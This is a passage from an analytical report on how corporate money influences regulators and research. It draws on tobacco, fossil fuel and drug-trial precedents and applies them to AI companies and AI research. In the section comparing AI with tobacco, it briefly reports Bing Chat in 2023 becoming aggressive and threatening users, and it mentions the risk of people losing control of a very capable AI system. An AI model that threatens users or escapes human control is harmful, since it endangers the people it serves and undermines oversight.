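A lost vote doesn't show that a company's money had no effect. If lobbying raises a developer's chance of blocking a bill from 20% to 40%, the developer will still lose six times out of ten. It may also have won amendments before losing the final vote. Companies have the most reason to spend when a bill is both costly to them and likely to pass, so a simple comparison of spending and results can make effective lobbying look useless.

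If influence leads a senator to drop the idea of licensing AI developers before anyone drafts a bill, there is no vote to count. Influence over which issues officials consider at all is called agenda-setting, and experts named it in 15 of Wei and colleagues' 17 interviews, more often than any other channel.

A missing bill doesn't prove influence, because legislators drop most ideas for ordinary reasons. A critic who treats both weak laws and missing laws as signs of capture has made the claim of capture impossible to refute. To test that claim, a researcher would need a specific proposal, a dated draft that contained it, and a record of who asked for its removal.

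### Separating cause from coincidence

To show that money changed a decision, a researcher has to estimate what the same people would have decided without it. Nobody can observe that directly, but several research designs can approximate it.

Random assignment gives the most reliable evidence, because the funded and unfunded groups then differ only in the money and by chance. Carpenter and Moss consider it impossible for most questions about laws and agencies. It is more practical for questions about testing, as an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat showed. For AI, researchers could plant known flaws in several models, draw lots to decide whether the developer or an independent fund pays each evaluator, and count how many flaws each evaluator reports. Suitable models and evaluators exist, but there do not appear to be any results from such an experiment. Developers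 would have to cooperate, and with so few evaluators the experiment could detect only a large bias.

When grants can't be assigned by lottery, researchers can compare recipients' behavior before and after a grant. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) did this using comments on US federal rules from 2003 to 2016 and the tax records of large companies' foundations. A nonprofit was 76% more likely to comment on the same rule as a company if it had received the company's money in the preceding year. The comparison accounts for each pair's usual tendency to comment on the same rules, so a long-standing alliance cannot explain the result. The nonprofit's comments also resembled the company's most closely in the year after a grant.

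This could mean that the nonprofits sold their support, or that the companies funded them just when the two happened to agree. Bertrand and colleagues cannot rule out the second explanation, though it would require very precise timing. Either way, officials who don't know about the grant may mistake the nonprofit's comment for independent support.

Researchers could repeat part of this study for AI today. Tran and colleagues have collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal notices related to AI, and company foundations must report their grants to the tax authorities. Private lobbying is much harder to study because US disclosure forms list the client, the payment, the topic and the agency or chamber lobbied, but not what the lobbyist asked for.

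A job move can serve the same purpose as a grant. Tabakovic and Wollmann studied more than a million US patent applications and found that examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them. The result holds when comparing the same examiner's decisions on different firms, so differences in how hard examiners work or how generous they are cannot explain it. The patent office also assigns applications almost at random within each specialism, so examiners cannot have simply picked the easy ones.

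Examiners were also more generous to firms in the same postal district as their eventual employer, where they might have hoped to work, and the favouritism was greatest in years when firms were hiring. This is good evidence that the prospect of a job changed decisions. Other inventors later cited the favoured patents 21% to 27% less often, which suggests that the decisions were also worse. Tabakovic and Wollmann do not recommend banning examiners from moving to these firms, partly because the hope of a better job may make examiners work harder.

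A similar study of AI would need a record of each official's decisions about each developer, along with the dates of any job moves. No such public record appears to exist. Even with a complete record, an agency that deals with four or five frontier companies makes far too few decisions for this kind of statistical analysis.

Researchers can also match funded studies with unfunded ones on the same question and compare the conclusions. Papers on AI are easy to collect, but reliable funding records are hard to find. Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked journal editors' CVs and found that other public sources revealed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded the editors. Hidden funding makes bias look smaller than it is. Suppose 60% of funded papers and 40% of unfunded papers favour a company's product. If half of the papers counted as unfunded secretly had funding, 50% of that group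 would be favourable, and the apparent gap would shrink from 20 percentage points to 10.

Complete records would not remove the selection effect, so the researcher would also have to match scientists on their earlier findings. Some company-supported studies cannot be compared with an independent study, because only the company could provide the data.

Internal documents can show what people at a company were trying to do, which statistics cannot. In an earlier paper, Bak-Coleman and colleagues explain that non-disclosure agreements bind most scientists at technology companies, so outsiders depend heavily on leaks and lawsuits. Lawsuits against tobacco companies made many such records public. For AI, the best-known case so far is Elon Musk's suit accusing OpenAI's leaders of betraying its nonprofit mission. Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging* reports 11 days of testimony, more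 than 20 witnesses and hundreds of exhibits. In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it never ruled on the accusation itself. The trial record is useful for studying how OpenAI's leaders treated its founding purpose, but the case was not about evaluators or regulators.

Documents can also mislead. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railways, because he expected the commission to come to share the railways' views. Scholars have quoted his letter ever since as proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss point out that it is only a prediction by someone with an interest in the matter, not evidence of what the commission went on to do. An AI executive's email boasting of a regulator's support would have the same weakness, unless the regulator's decisions supported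 the claim.

### A ladder of evidence

Evidence about money and influence can be sorted into five rungs.

| Rung | What someone has shown | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | A company or donor has the means and a reason to influence a decision | Anthropic has far more money than the bodies that test its models, and a bad test result could delay a release |
| Tie | Money, a job or access connects the donor to the person deciding | Bak-Coleman and colleagues find disclosable ties in 49% of papers |
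| Association | People with ties decide differently from people without them | Papers with industry ties are scarcer in research on how platforms work, according to Bak-Coleman and colleagues |
| Causal effect | The decision would have been different without the money | Tabakovic and Wollmann find that patent examiners favour future employers |
| Public harm | The changed decision left the public worse off | Hypothetical: an official hoping for a job waives a test that would have caught a flaw, and the flaw injures users |

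Showing capture requires evidence on the top two rungs, and both pieces must concern the same decision. A disaster after an AI release would show harm but not capture, because the evaluators might have missed the flaw through poor testing. *Hall of Mirrors* shows more than an association but less than a causal effect, because its comparison within pairs rules out only some rival explanations.

Governments can act before they have the strongest kind of evidence. Carpenter and Moss accept that citizens and policymakers will almost always have to judge from inconclusive data. How much evidence they need depends on the action they are considering. A financial tie is enough to justify asking an evaluator to disclose a contract or an official to step aside, since both requests impose little burden and neither implies wrongdoing. Accusing a named official of favouring a company requires evidence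 that the tie affected the official's decision.

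## How tobacco, fossil fuel and drug companies influenced research

Researchers know much more about how older industries influenced science than they do about AI companies, because lawsuits forced tobacco companies to release internal documents and most drug trial reports disclose who funded them. Critics of AI companies often cite these older industries as a warning. Whether the warning applies depends on how the older companies got the research they wanted and whether an AI company could do the same.

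### The tobacco industry's research bodies

In the early 1950s, American tobacco companies faced growing evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. John W. Hill, who headed a public relations firm, convinced their chief executives that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it. In 1954 the companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, the companies planned to draw more attention to scientists who doubted the link between smoking and disease, partly by funding research.

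The companies told the public that the committee would fund independent research on whether smoking caused cancer. Documents from Brown & Williamson, one of the companies, show that the committee's real purpose was to convince people that nobody had proved smoking was dangerous, as Bero explains in *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*, a chapter published by the European Environment Agency.

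The council had an advisory board of well-respected scientists, but it did not review every project. From 1966 the industry's lawyers made many of the funding decisions. Between 1972 and 1991 the council gave at least $14.6 million to "special projects", which lawyers helped to choose, design and publicise. In 1978 Brown & Williamson's general counsel told his chief executive that some of these projects were meant to find scientists "who might serve as industry witnesses in lawsuits".

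Law firms that represented tobacco companies also paid for research directly. Some of it examined whether genes, stress or a low-protein diet could explain illnesses that other scientists blamed on smoking. A sound study of stress can still help a cigarette company in court if it gives the jury another possible cause to consider.

By the 1980s the argument had moved to second-hand smoke. In 1988 Philip Morris, R. J. Reynolds and Lorillard founded the Center for Indoor Air Research, which awarded two sets of grants. A scientific board reviewed one set, worth $11.2 million from 1989 to 1993, and 70% of those projects were about indoor pollutants other than tobacco smoke. Tobacco executives reviewed the other set, worth $4.0 million, and almost two-thirds of those projects were about second-hand smoke. Most of them measured how much smoke people were exposed to, not how it affected their health,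 which suited the industry's claim that exposure was too low to matter.

An outsider who judged the centre by its peer-reviewed grants would therefore have seen respectable science with little bearing on tobacco. The executives kept closer control of the projects that mattered to them. Six of the centre's researchers testified at government hearings, all in support of the industry's position. One of its studies concluded that good ventilation could keep the air clean despite moderate smoking. A congressional subcommittee later found that the study's data had been altered and fabricated.

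### What the lawsuits brought out

Whistleblowers leaked the first internal tobacco industry documents in the mid-1990s. Millions more became public through a lawsuit by Minnesota and a health insurer, and through the 1998 Master Settlement Agreement between tobacco companies and 46 states. The agreement also dissolved the Council for Tobacco Research, the Center for Indoor Air Research and the industry's trade association. A 2006 court ruling barred American tobacco companies from rebuilding these organizations under other names, according to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?*.

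The documents contained facts that nobody could have learned from published papers. Philip Morris bought a German laboratory in 1970 and hired a Swedish professor, Ragnar Rylander, to coordinate its work. Rylander reported the results to executives in the United States, who decided what to publish. The executives withheld studies showing that the smoke from a cigarette's burning end is more toxic than the smoke a smoker inhales. A commission at the University of Geneva later concluded that Rylander had acted as a sponsored agent of the industry while presenting himself as an independent expert.

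Companies also tried to avoid learning things that could be used against them. In 1986 a lawyer at Brown & Williamson worried that research by its British parent could help people who sued. He advised the parent company to get good lawyers and "cease producing information" abroad that might be useful to plaintiffs.

The clearest case of a company changing a finding comes from Japan. In 1981 Takeshi Hirayama published an influential study linking second-hand smoke to lung cancer. The industry replied that some people counted as non-smokers in such studies had smoked, so their own smoking might explain their cancers. Tobacco companies paid for a new study of Japanese couples to support this argument. Japanese scientists carried it out, but a tobacco industry law firm managed the project and a tobacco company scientist supervised it. An industry consultant, Peter Lee, published the results as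 sole author, acknowledging only money from "several companies of the tobacco industry". Eiji Yano, one of the Japanese researchers, had kept the original data and found that Lee had left out data that did not support the industry's argument, and that the full data changed the conclusion.

Most interference was less blatant. *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study* describes a study of smoke exposure in American homes and workplaces, which its backers designed to head off workplace smoking rules. R. J. Reynolds never clearly disclosed how much it had helped to design and run the study. The researchers pooled workplaces that restricted smoking with workplaces that allowed it, which made the comparison with homes misleading. Suppose non-smokers breathe 10 units of smoke in offices that allow smoking, 1 unit in offices that ban it, and 7 units at home with a smoker. The average across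 equal numbers of both kinds of office is 5.5 units, so work looks cleaner than home, even though people in offices that allow smoking breathe more smoke at work. The comparison would be useless for deciding whether to restrict smoking at work, even if every measurement were accurate.

Companies also tried to change how regulators weigh evidence. In the 1990s Philip Morris promoted standards that it called "good epidemiological practices". Under these standards, officials would have had to disregard any study in which exposure less than doubled the risk, however large or careful the study was. That would have excluded a large European study which found that second-hand smoke raised the risk of lung cancer by about 16% for people married to smokers. The European Union had not adopted this rule by late 2000. The industry had more success in the United States, where it helped bring about laws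 that opened federally funded research data to public requests and let companies challenge the quality of information that agencies use.

Sharing data is good scientific practice, and Yano could expose the Japanese study only because he had kept the data. The American laws are flawed because they cover government-funded research but not company-funded research.

The tobacco industry's criticisms of research were sometimes valid. The US Environmental Protection Agency revised its report on second-hand smoke in response to valid criticisms from tobacco companies before classifying the smoke as a cause of cancer in 1992, and Bero accepts that this improved the report. The volume of comments probably also delayed it.

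### How closely conclusions followed the money

To find out whether the projects described in internal documents were typical, Deborah Barnes and Bero collected 106 review articles on the health effects of passive smoking, published between 1980 and 1995. A review article summarises other people's studies, and busy officials often read it instead of the studies themselves. Of the 106 reviews, 39 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, according to BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*. Three quarters of the articles did not disclose their funding.

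Barnes and Bero then looked for features associated with a conclusion of "not harmful", holding the other features constant. An odds ratio of 1 means no association.

| Feature of the review article | Odds ratio for "not harmful" | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Tobacco industry sponsorship | 88.4 | 16.4 to 476.5 |
| Quality score | 1.5 | under 0.1 to 67.5 |
| No peer review | 1.3 | 0.3 to 5.4 |
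| Lung cancer, compared with other outcomes | 1.6 | 0.2 to 10.3 |
| Heart disease, compared with other outcomes | 1.6 | 0.2 to 14.7 |
| Year of publication | 1.1 | 0.9 to 1.3 |

People often misreport the first number, an odds ratio of 88.4. The BMJ item says that industry-affiliated reviews were 88 times more likely to find no harm, which confuses odds with probability. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 10% of independent reviews had found no harm, an odds ratio of 88.4 would imply that about 91% of industry-affiliated reviews did, roughly nine times the share. That is still a large gap, and even the bottom of the confidence interval would imply about 65%.

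The results for the other features are much less informative. The interval for quality runs from under 0.1 to 67.5, so the study could have detected only a very large effect of quality. It supports the claim that sponsorship mattered, but it doesn't rule out an effect of quality.

The study also doesn't show whether company money changed authors' minds. The documents suggest that selection played at least some part, since the companies set out to find sympathetic experts. Either way, the effect on an official who reads many reviews is similar.

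Many articles that favored the tobacco industry reached officials through industry-sponsored conferences. Bero and colleagues compared 297 articles from conference proceedings on passive smoking with 100 from ordinary journals. The conference articles had not been peer reviewed but looked much the same to a casual reader. Of the conference articles, 46% agreed with the industry that tobacco smoke was not harmful, compared with 20% of the journal articles. Only 22% of the conference articles disclosed their funding, compared with 60% of the journal articles.

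The tobacco industry replied that journals prefer studies that find an effect, so independent reviewers saw a skewed sample. Bero found that about 20% of the peer-reviewed studies on passive smoking reported no statistically significant effect, and that these studies took about two years longer to be published. She calls the industry's argument invalid, which goes a little too far. Her figures show that null results do get published, but the delay could still tilt a review towards finding harm. The American Cancer Society, which campaigns against smoking, supported Bero's chapter, so she has a conflict of interest too, but anyone can check her account against the public documents.

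### ExxonMobil's two audiences

Scientists at Exxon, now ExxonMobil, published some of their climate research in academic journals. This is an important difference from the record of tobacco companies, with which oil companies are often grouped. Bak-Coleman and colleagues write that in the late 1970s Exxon produced compelling evidence of climate change and remarkably accurate predictions of warming, and chose not to disclose them. Their claim about disclosure is too simple, given the research that Exxon's scientists published.

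The stronger complaint is that the company told the wider public something different. In 2017 Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes compared its scientific papers and internal documents with the opinion-style advertisements it had bought in The New York Times. They found that the company mostly accepted in its papers and internal documents that people were warming the climate, but mostly cast doubt on this in the advertisements. In 2023 they and Stefan Rahmstorf compared the company's old temperature projections with later temperatures and found that most were accurate.

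ExxonMobil rejected the accusation. It objected, among other things, that the first study compared Exxon's science with Mobil's advertisements, although the two were separate companies until 1999. This is a fair point, since Mobil's advertisements before the merger couldn't show that Exxon had contradicted its own science. Supran and Oreskes responded by studying many more advertisements, and concluded that Exxon, Mobil and the merged company had each misled the public.

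ExxonMobil could let its scientists publish accurate papers because very few voters read them. Fossil fuel companies also sponsored work on personal carbon footprints, which Bak-Coleman and colleagues regard as a way to shift attention from fossil fuels to the people who use them.

### Drug trials that pass every quality check

Drug trials are a better test of how ordinary funding, as opposed to organised deception, affects research. They follow similar formats and usually declare a sponsor, so researchers can group them by sponsor and compare the results. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* counts hundreds of studies of industry influence published since the mid-1990s.

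*Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, covers 75 papers that together compared more than 8,000 trials of drugs and medical devices. Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). The evidence on side effects came from only four papers and was too imprecise to show a difference in either direction.

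If half of independent trials favour a drug, a risk ratio of 1.27 means that about 64% of sponsored trials do. That is equivalent to an odds ratio of about 1.7, compared with the 88 that Barnes and Bero found for passive smoking. Company money is associated with favourable findings in both fields, but much more strongly in passive smoking. One likely reason is that someone writing a review has far more room for judgement than someone running a trial to a fixed protocol.

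The sponsored trials did not look worse by the usual standards. Lundh and colleagues found no difference in how researchers assigned patients to treatments, how many patients they lost track of, or whether they reported the outcomes they had planned to report. Sponsored trials were better at blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who receives which treatment.

A careful trial can still favour its sponsor because quality checks assess whether researchers answered their question properly, not whether it was the right question. One way to favour the sponsor is through the choice of comparator, the treatment that patients in the other group receive. If a new drug and a full dose of an old one each help 50% of patients, but a low dose of the old one helps only 40%, a company can run a flawless trial with a true result and still make its drug look better by testing it against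 the low dose.

Companies can also influence research through the choice of which outcome to measure. The heart drugs in Holman and Bruner's history were killing people, yet researchers could accurately record that patients had a regular heartbeat.

Selective publication can mislead even if every trial is fair. A company might run ten trials of a drug and get favourable results in four. If it publishes those four and only two of the others, two thirds of the published trials will favour the drug, compared with 40% of all the trials. Checking each of the six papers for flaws would not reveal this.

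Medical Xpress (2017), reporting on the review, adds "spin" to this list, meaning a conclusion more favorable than the results. Lundh and colleagues found some direct evidence of spin, based on six papers, in that conclusions matched results less often in sponsored studies than in others.

Drug companies pay for large trials when earlier work suggests that a drug is promising, so their trials ought to succeed more often. This could be an innocent explanation for at least part of the gap. The Cochrane reviewers write that sponsorship "leads to" more favourable results, which is a stronger claim than a comparison of this kind can prove. But picking promising drugs would not explain why the conclusions of sponsored trials fit their results less well, so it is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

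More recent figures fit the same pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* looked at 409 industry-sponsored trials. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials funded only by companies and in 80% of those with mixed funding. Successful trials probably attract more citations, so both percentages are likely higher than they would be for all trials.

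Bero also co-wrote the Cochrane review, so the passive smoking study and the drug review are not fully independent evidence. But other researchers had already found similar results for drugs, and the comparisons in the review come from many teams.

### What AI companies could copy

AI companies have more control over the evidence about their products than tobacco companies did. People who study chatbots often need the developer's data, whereas Hirayama could study lung cancer in smokers' wives without a cigarette manufacturer's cooperation.

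In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes became aggressive and threatened its users. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points out that Microsoft fixed the faults but never published a report on their causes. That was probably ordinary public relations and not a plot, but other developers lost the chance to learn from the faults.

Technology companies may also avoid collecting awkward evidence. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe documents that four Meta employees gave Congress to support their claim that the company had hidden research on risks to children. The employees said Meta's lawyers had told researchers not to gather sensitive data, including data about children using its virtual reality headsets. Meta says any deletions were to protect minors' privacy. The lawyers' alleged instruction resembles the advice from Brown & Williamson's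 lawyer, although privacy law can give a company good reason not to hold data on children.

Like the tobacco companies, AI developers help fund the academic field that might criticise them. They also employ some of the people who advise governments on AI. Casper and colleagues criticise a 2024 article calling for "evidence-based" AI policy because five of its seventeen authors had ties to for-profit companies that the article didn't disclose. The five included a vice president at Meta and co-founders of AI start-ups. The authors should have disclosed these ties, but the positions were public, whereas Rylander's arrangement with Philip Morris was secret for decades.

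Casper and colleagues also note that opponents of AI rules can sound much like those who once opposed rules on tobacco and carbon. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to do nothing about smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called climate science "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". In 2024 several members of Congress complained that a California AI bill focused too much on hypothetical risks.

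This resemblance is weak evidence, because people ask for more evidence both when they want to stall and when the existing evidence is poor. The tobacco companies' demand was dishonest because they were hiding some of the evidence, and nobody has shown that the members of Congress were doing so. Casper and colleagues themselves warn against drawing conclusions from quotations out of context. They suggest that if evidence is lacking, the first AI rules should require companies to produce and share it, which is sensible whether or not the people asking for evidence are sincere.

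The drug trials may be the most useful precedent for testing AI models. A developer could compare a new model's safeguards with those of an unusually weak older model, or count how often the model refuses crude requests when subtle ones pose the real danger. It could also commission ten outside tests and publish only six. Checking only whether each published test was done competently would reveal none of this. Evaluators would also need to know who chose the questions and how many tests went unpublished.

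### Where the comparison breaks down

The tobacco industry flatly denied the harms of its products for decades. Frontier AI companies would find such denial hard to sustain now, because their leaders have said publicly that AI could be catastrophic and the companies publish reports on dangerous abilities they find in their own models.

The same openness makes bias harder to measure. Barnes and Bero knew in advance which conclusion a tobacco company would want. An AI developer wants people to think its next model is safe enough to release but, as Stigler's theory would predict, it may also gain if they think AI in general is dangerous enough to need licensing. Anyone repeating the passive smoking study for AI would have to decide which findings count as "favourable" before reading the papers, and reasonable people would disagree. ExxonMobil's example also suggests that a company that is frank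 in its technical reports may not be as frank with voters or legislators.

When tobacco companies denied that smoking was dangerous, smokers were already dying, and epidemiologists could count the deaths. Some harms from AI can also be counted already, but others, such as people losing control of a very capable system, haven't happened. For those, a good record so far offers limited reassurance. Casper and colleagues mention the space shuttle Challenger, which completed nine successful flights before it exploded on the tenth.

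Doubt about whether AI will cause a catastrophe is easier to spread than doubt about the harms of smoking, because there are no deaths to count that could settle the argument. But for the same reason, much of the doubt is genuine. Scientists can disagree about a forecast without being influenced by a company grant, whereas by the 1980s a scientist who denied that smoking was harmful was ignoring extensive data. Climate change is a closer parallel because Exxon's projections were also forecasts, and it took decades before people could check them.

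Cigarette companies competed for customers but jointly funded the Council for Tobacco Research and the Center for Indoor Air Research, because evidence that smoking kills threatened all of them. AI companies will probably also expose a rival's weaknesses more readily than weaknesses they share, so competition between them is a limited safeguard.

Research funded by a competitor can also be biased. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* examined reviews on whether artificial sweeteners affect weight. Three of the four reviews sponsored by sweetener companies had favourable results, compared with one of the 23 without industry sponsorship. All four reviews sponsored by competing industries reached unfavourable conclusions, and three of them had a high risk of bias. The samples are small, but they suggest that rivalry between companies may produce two biased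 bodies of research instead of an accurate one. Readers who know who funded each can still learn something from the disagreement.

No archive of AI company documents compares with the tobacco papers. The leaks from Meta and the exhibits from Elon Musk's case against OpenAI cover only a few disputes at two companies. Outsiders took about forty years from the founding of the Tobacco Industry Research Committee to learn how it really worked, so the lack of similar revelations about AI companies proves very little about what they are doing, and it isn't evidence against them. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* describes a 1989 planning document showing that tobacco companies knew their voluntary agreements with governments were ineffective and promoted them partly to avoid binding rules. Outsiders currently have no way to confirm or rule out the same motive at an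 AI company.

The tobacco archive exists because dozens of states sued an industry whose product had killed a huge number of people. Companies that behaved better were less likely to have their files opened, so the best-documented cases are probably worse than average. The drug trials are a better basis for a first guess at how much ordinary company funding might bias AI research, because the researchers who studied them compared whole fields and not only the companies that ended up in court.

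## Company money in research on AI and social media

Several researchers have counted the ties between technology companies and the academics who study their products. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) was one of the first papers to compare these companies systematically with the tobacco industry. Its title alludes to Project Whitecoat, under which Philip Morris looked for European scientists who might testify against limits on second-hand smoke.

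### Professors at four universities

Abdalla and Abdalla listed 267 tenure-track computer science researchers at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. They searched websites and CVs for evidence of funding from 14 large technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They could determine the funding of 149 professors, of whom 77 (52%) had received a grant or award from at least one of the companies. When they also counted company-funded doctoral or postdoctoral study and past jobs, including internships, the share rose to 84%.

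Both percentages leave out professors whose websites gave too little information. The 77 are 29% of the full list. If all 118 professors with unknown funding had also received company money, the share would be 73%, so the true figure could be anywhere between 29% and 73%. The 84% also counts a summer internship from long ago the same as a large current grant.

Abdalla and Abdalla worry most about people who work on AI ethics, because governments rely on academics for advice. Among professors with a recent paper on ethics or fairness, 58% of those with known funding had received company money (19 of 33), the same share as for AI researchers in general (48 of 83). At these universities, companies seem to have funded people who worked on AI whether or not they wrote about ethics.

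From 2015 on, at least two large technology companies a year also bought the top tier of sponsorship at NeurIPS, the leading machine learning conference. Between 2015 and 2019, all but one of its ethics workshops had at least one organiser with a current or recent tie to these companies. The exception was about AI in finance and featured the heads of AI at four big banks.

Abdalla and Abdalla accept that they cannot prove intent without internal documents. They also admit that they chose tobacco partly for the gut reaction it provokes, which is a reason to judge their numbers separately from their analogy. They warn that four elite universities do not represent all academics. Casper and colleagues omit this warning when they reproduce the results, and write that "the large majority of academic CS faculty" have taken money from these companies or worked for them.

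Abdalla and Abdalla point out that Google itself questioned critical research by a nonprofit, the Campaign for Accountability, because the group's money came from Oracle, which stood to gain from hurting Google. If that is a fair reason for scepticism, it applies equally to research funded by Google.

### Company authors on AI papers

The data from the four universities predate ChatGPT. More recent counts cover far more papers but a narrower kind of tie to companies. In *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) examined 58,687 papers on natural language processing, the field behind chatbots, and labelled each author's stated employer as a company or not. They found that 27.65% of the papers had at least one author who listed a company as their employer. The share stayed below a quarter between 2002 and 2018, peaked at 36% in 2022 and was still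 above a third in 2024.

About nine in ten of the 16,226 papers with a company author also had an academic author, while 1,574 did not. Company authors were more common at the most prestigious venues, appearing on 35% of papers at EMNLP, one of the field's top conferences, compared with 18% of workshop papers.

Bosten and Kleinberg count every company affiliation as a conflict of interest, but they do not measure whether the papers were biased or take a position on whether the ties do harm. The share of papers with a company affiliation also depends on how many authors each paper has. If 6% of all authors worked for companies and teams formed at random, about 17% of three-author papers and 31% of six-author papers would include a company author. Longer author lists could therefore explain some of the rise. But the count misses grants, free computing and past jobs, so the share of papers with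 some kind of tie is probably higher.

Researchers cite company papers on AI much more often than academic ones. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compares 1,527 company papers on generative AI with 3,578 academic ones, all from 2020 to March 2025. The company papers made up 30% of the total but received 60% of the citations. Gnewuch (2025) found in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* that 12% of industry-funded AI papers from 2018 to 2022 were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of those with none. Industry-funded papers also mainly cited one another.

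Companies built many of the models that everyone else studies, so their papers would attract citations regardless of who funded them. But a student who learns the field from its most-cited papers will learn much of it from companies, which can reinforce a selection effect.

### Ties in social media research

The closest measured case is in research on social media, not AI. In a January 2026 study, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues used public records to link 49% of 295 papers to industry through funding, employment or collaboration that journals require authors to declare. A reader could have identified such a tie from the paper itself in only 20% of the papers.

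A fairly small group of scientists with long-standing company relationships accounted for most of this. They published often in leading journals and also edited and reviewed for them. When Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues included ties among editors and reviewers, they estimated that only about one paper in five was independent of industry from start to finish.

That estimate is less alarming than it sounds, because one tied person among a paper's reviewers and editor is enough for the paper to count, even if the others judged it independently. If three reviewers and an editor handle each paper, and 21% of such people have ties, only 39% of the papers without a tied author would also avoid a tied reviewer or editor. That leaves 20% of all papers with no ties. About 80% of the papers had an industry tie, but nobody knows how many of them were influenced by it.

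The study's more important finding is that papers on how users share misinformation had company ties more often than papers on how platforms work. There were nearly twice as many misinformation papers, but each received about half as many academic citations on average, so the two groups had similar citation totals. The misinformation papers drew considerably more public attention overall. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues suspect that company support may be shifting attention from the platforms to their users.

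The researchers acknowledge that this is an association. Funding may have changed what scientists chose to study, or companies may have chosen scientists who already studied users. The study also measured research topics, not conclusions. Access to data may also explain the association. Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2025) describe how platforms gave outsiders some data on what users posted and shared, but very little on what users saw or how the algorithms chose it. Even scientists who had never taken company money would therefore have found users easier to study.

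Some of the people who did this research have ties to technology companies themselves. West was senior personnel on a $50,000 Meta grant in 2018, and Microsoft has funded the university centre he and another author belong to. They declared both ties, as they ask others to do.

Social media research neglected the product, but AI research may be skewed in a different direction. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) write in *Studying People to Study AI* that until very recently Anthropic, Google and OpenAI concentrated on what their models can do and how they behave, and paid less attention to how real users engage with them. Both gaps meant less research into how the products affect the people who use them.

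### A study on Meta's terms

Meta's collaboration with academics to study the 2020 US election shows that a company can control much of a research project without changing its results. Meta had to approve every experimental design, and the academics who led the project already had ties to the company. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that the independent observer who oversaw the work called the arrangement "independence by permission".

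The researchers published their plans in advance, which is meant to stop anyone from hiding awkward results. But during the study Meta introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content, which the papers didn't mention when first published. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to fitting air filters in factories only while someone is measuring the pollution.

Critics at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and elsewhere later found that a temporary change to Facebook's news feed had cut users' views of misinformation by at least 24%, according to University College Dublin. A change of that size could reverse a study's conclusion. Suppose Facebook's usual algorithm showed people 100 misleading posts and a feed without the algorithm showed them 90. A study would find that the algorithm increased the number of misleading posts people saw. If the temporary change cut the algorithm's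 number by 24%, to 76, the same study would find that the algorithm reduced it.

According to the Australian ADM+S Centre, the original researchers replied that their results "might have been different" under other changes to the algorithm, but that their findings stand. Both sides can be right, since the experiment may have measured those weeks accurately and still be a poor guide to Facebook at other times.

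Companies can also gain from inconsistent statistical standards. One study from the collaboration found that leaving the platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%. The p-value was 0.015, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 1.5% of the time. Correcting for the number of outcomes tested raised the p-value to 0.076, above the usual cut-off of 0.05, so the researchers did not count the effect as significant. Yet Meta had used a cut-off of 0.1 in its own research on how Facebook benefits well-being. The correction was good practice, and each paper may be defensible by itself, but if researchers hold possible harms to a stricter standard than benefits, the product will look better than it is.

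### Computing power, data and jobs

A company can influence academics without giving them a grant, because it has computing power, data and jobs that they want. No university can match the computing power in the largest developers' data centres, and even well-funded start-ups struggle to compete. In January, Fortune (2026) reported that a shortage of computing power was a possible reason for departures from Thinking Machines, a start-up led by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati. It also quoted a former OpenAI researcher who said that some people were leaving for "insane packages" at OpenAI. Universities can rarely match the pay at these companies.

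Plenty of useful AI research needs little computing, though. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. One interviewee put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000. Another couldn't run a planned $300,000 study of how people interact with AI after losing a major grant. The shortage of money therefore most limits studies of how AI affects people. Developers already hold much of the relevant evidence in their usage records.

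Outsiders have trouble seeing that evidence. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research surveyed its members for *State of Independent Technology Research 2026* (2026), and 72% of the independent AI researchers who responded called developers' lack of transparency a major barrier. The coalition campaigns for access and its members refuse money from large technology companies, so they don't represent the whole field. But they do have experience working without a company's help.

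Control over data can give social media companies leverage over researchers. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that X told some researchers to delete the data they had collected or pay $42,000 a month. Academics in another Meta project waited almost two years for a dataset and published several papers before anyone discovered that it left out nearly half of the users whose politics were known. There is no sign that the omission was deliberate, but nobody outside Meta could have checked the data against another source.

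Career prospects also make academics dependent on companies, though less visibly. Academics often move between universities and company laboratories, and a doctoral student who hopes to join one of these laboratories has a reason to work on problems that companies care about. In *A Study of Industry Influence in the Field of AI Research*, Berman, Williams and Cohen (2025) argue that university researchers absorb companies' commercial thinking and come to prefer methods that work at scale in many settings. They also found that researchers use the companies' interest to advance their own goals, so the influence runs in both directions.

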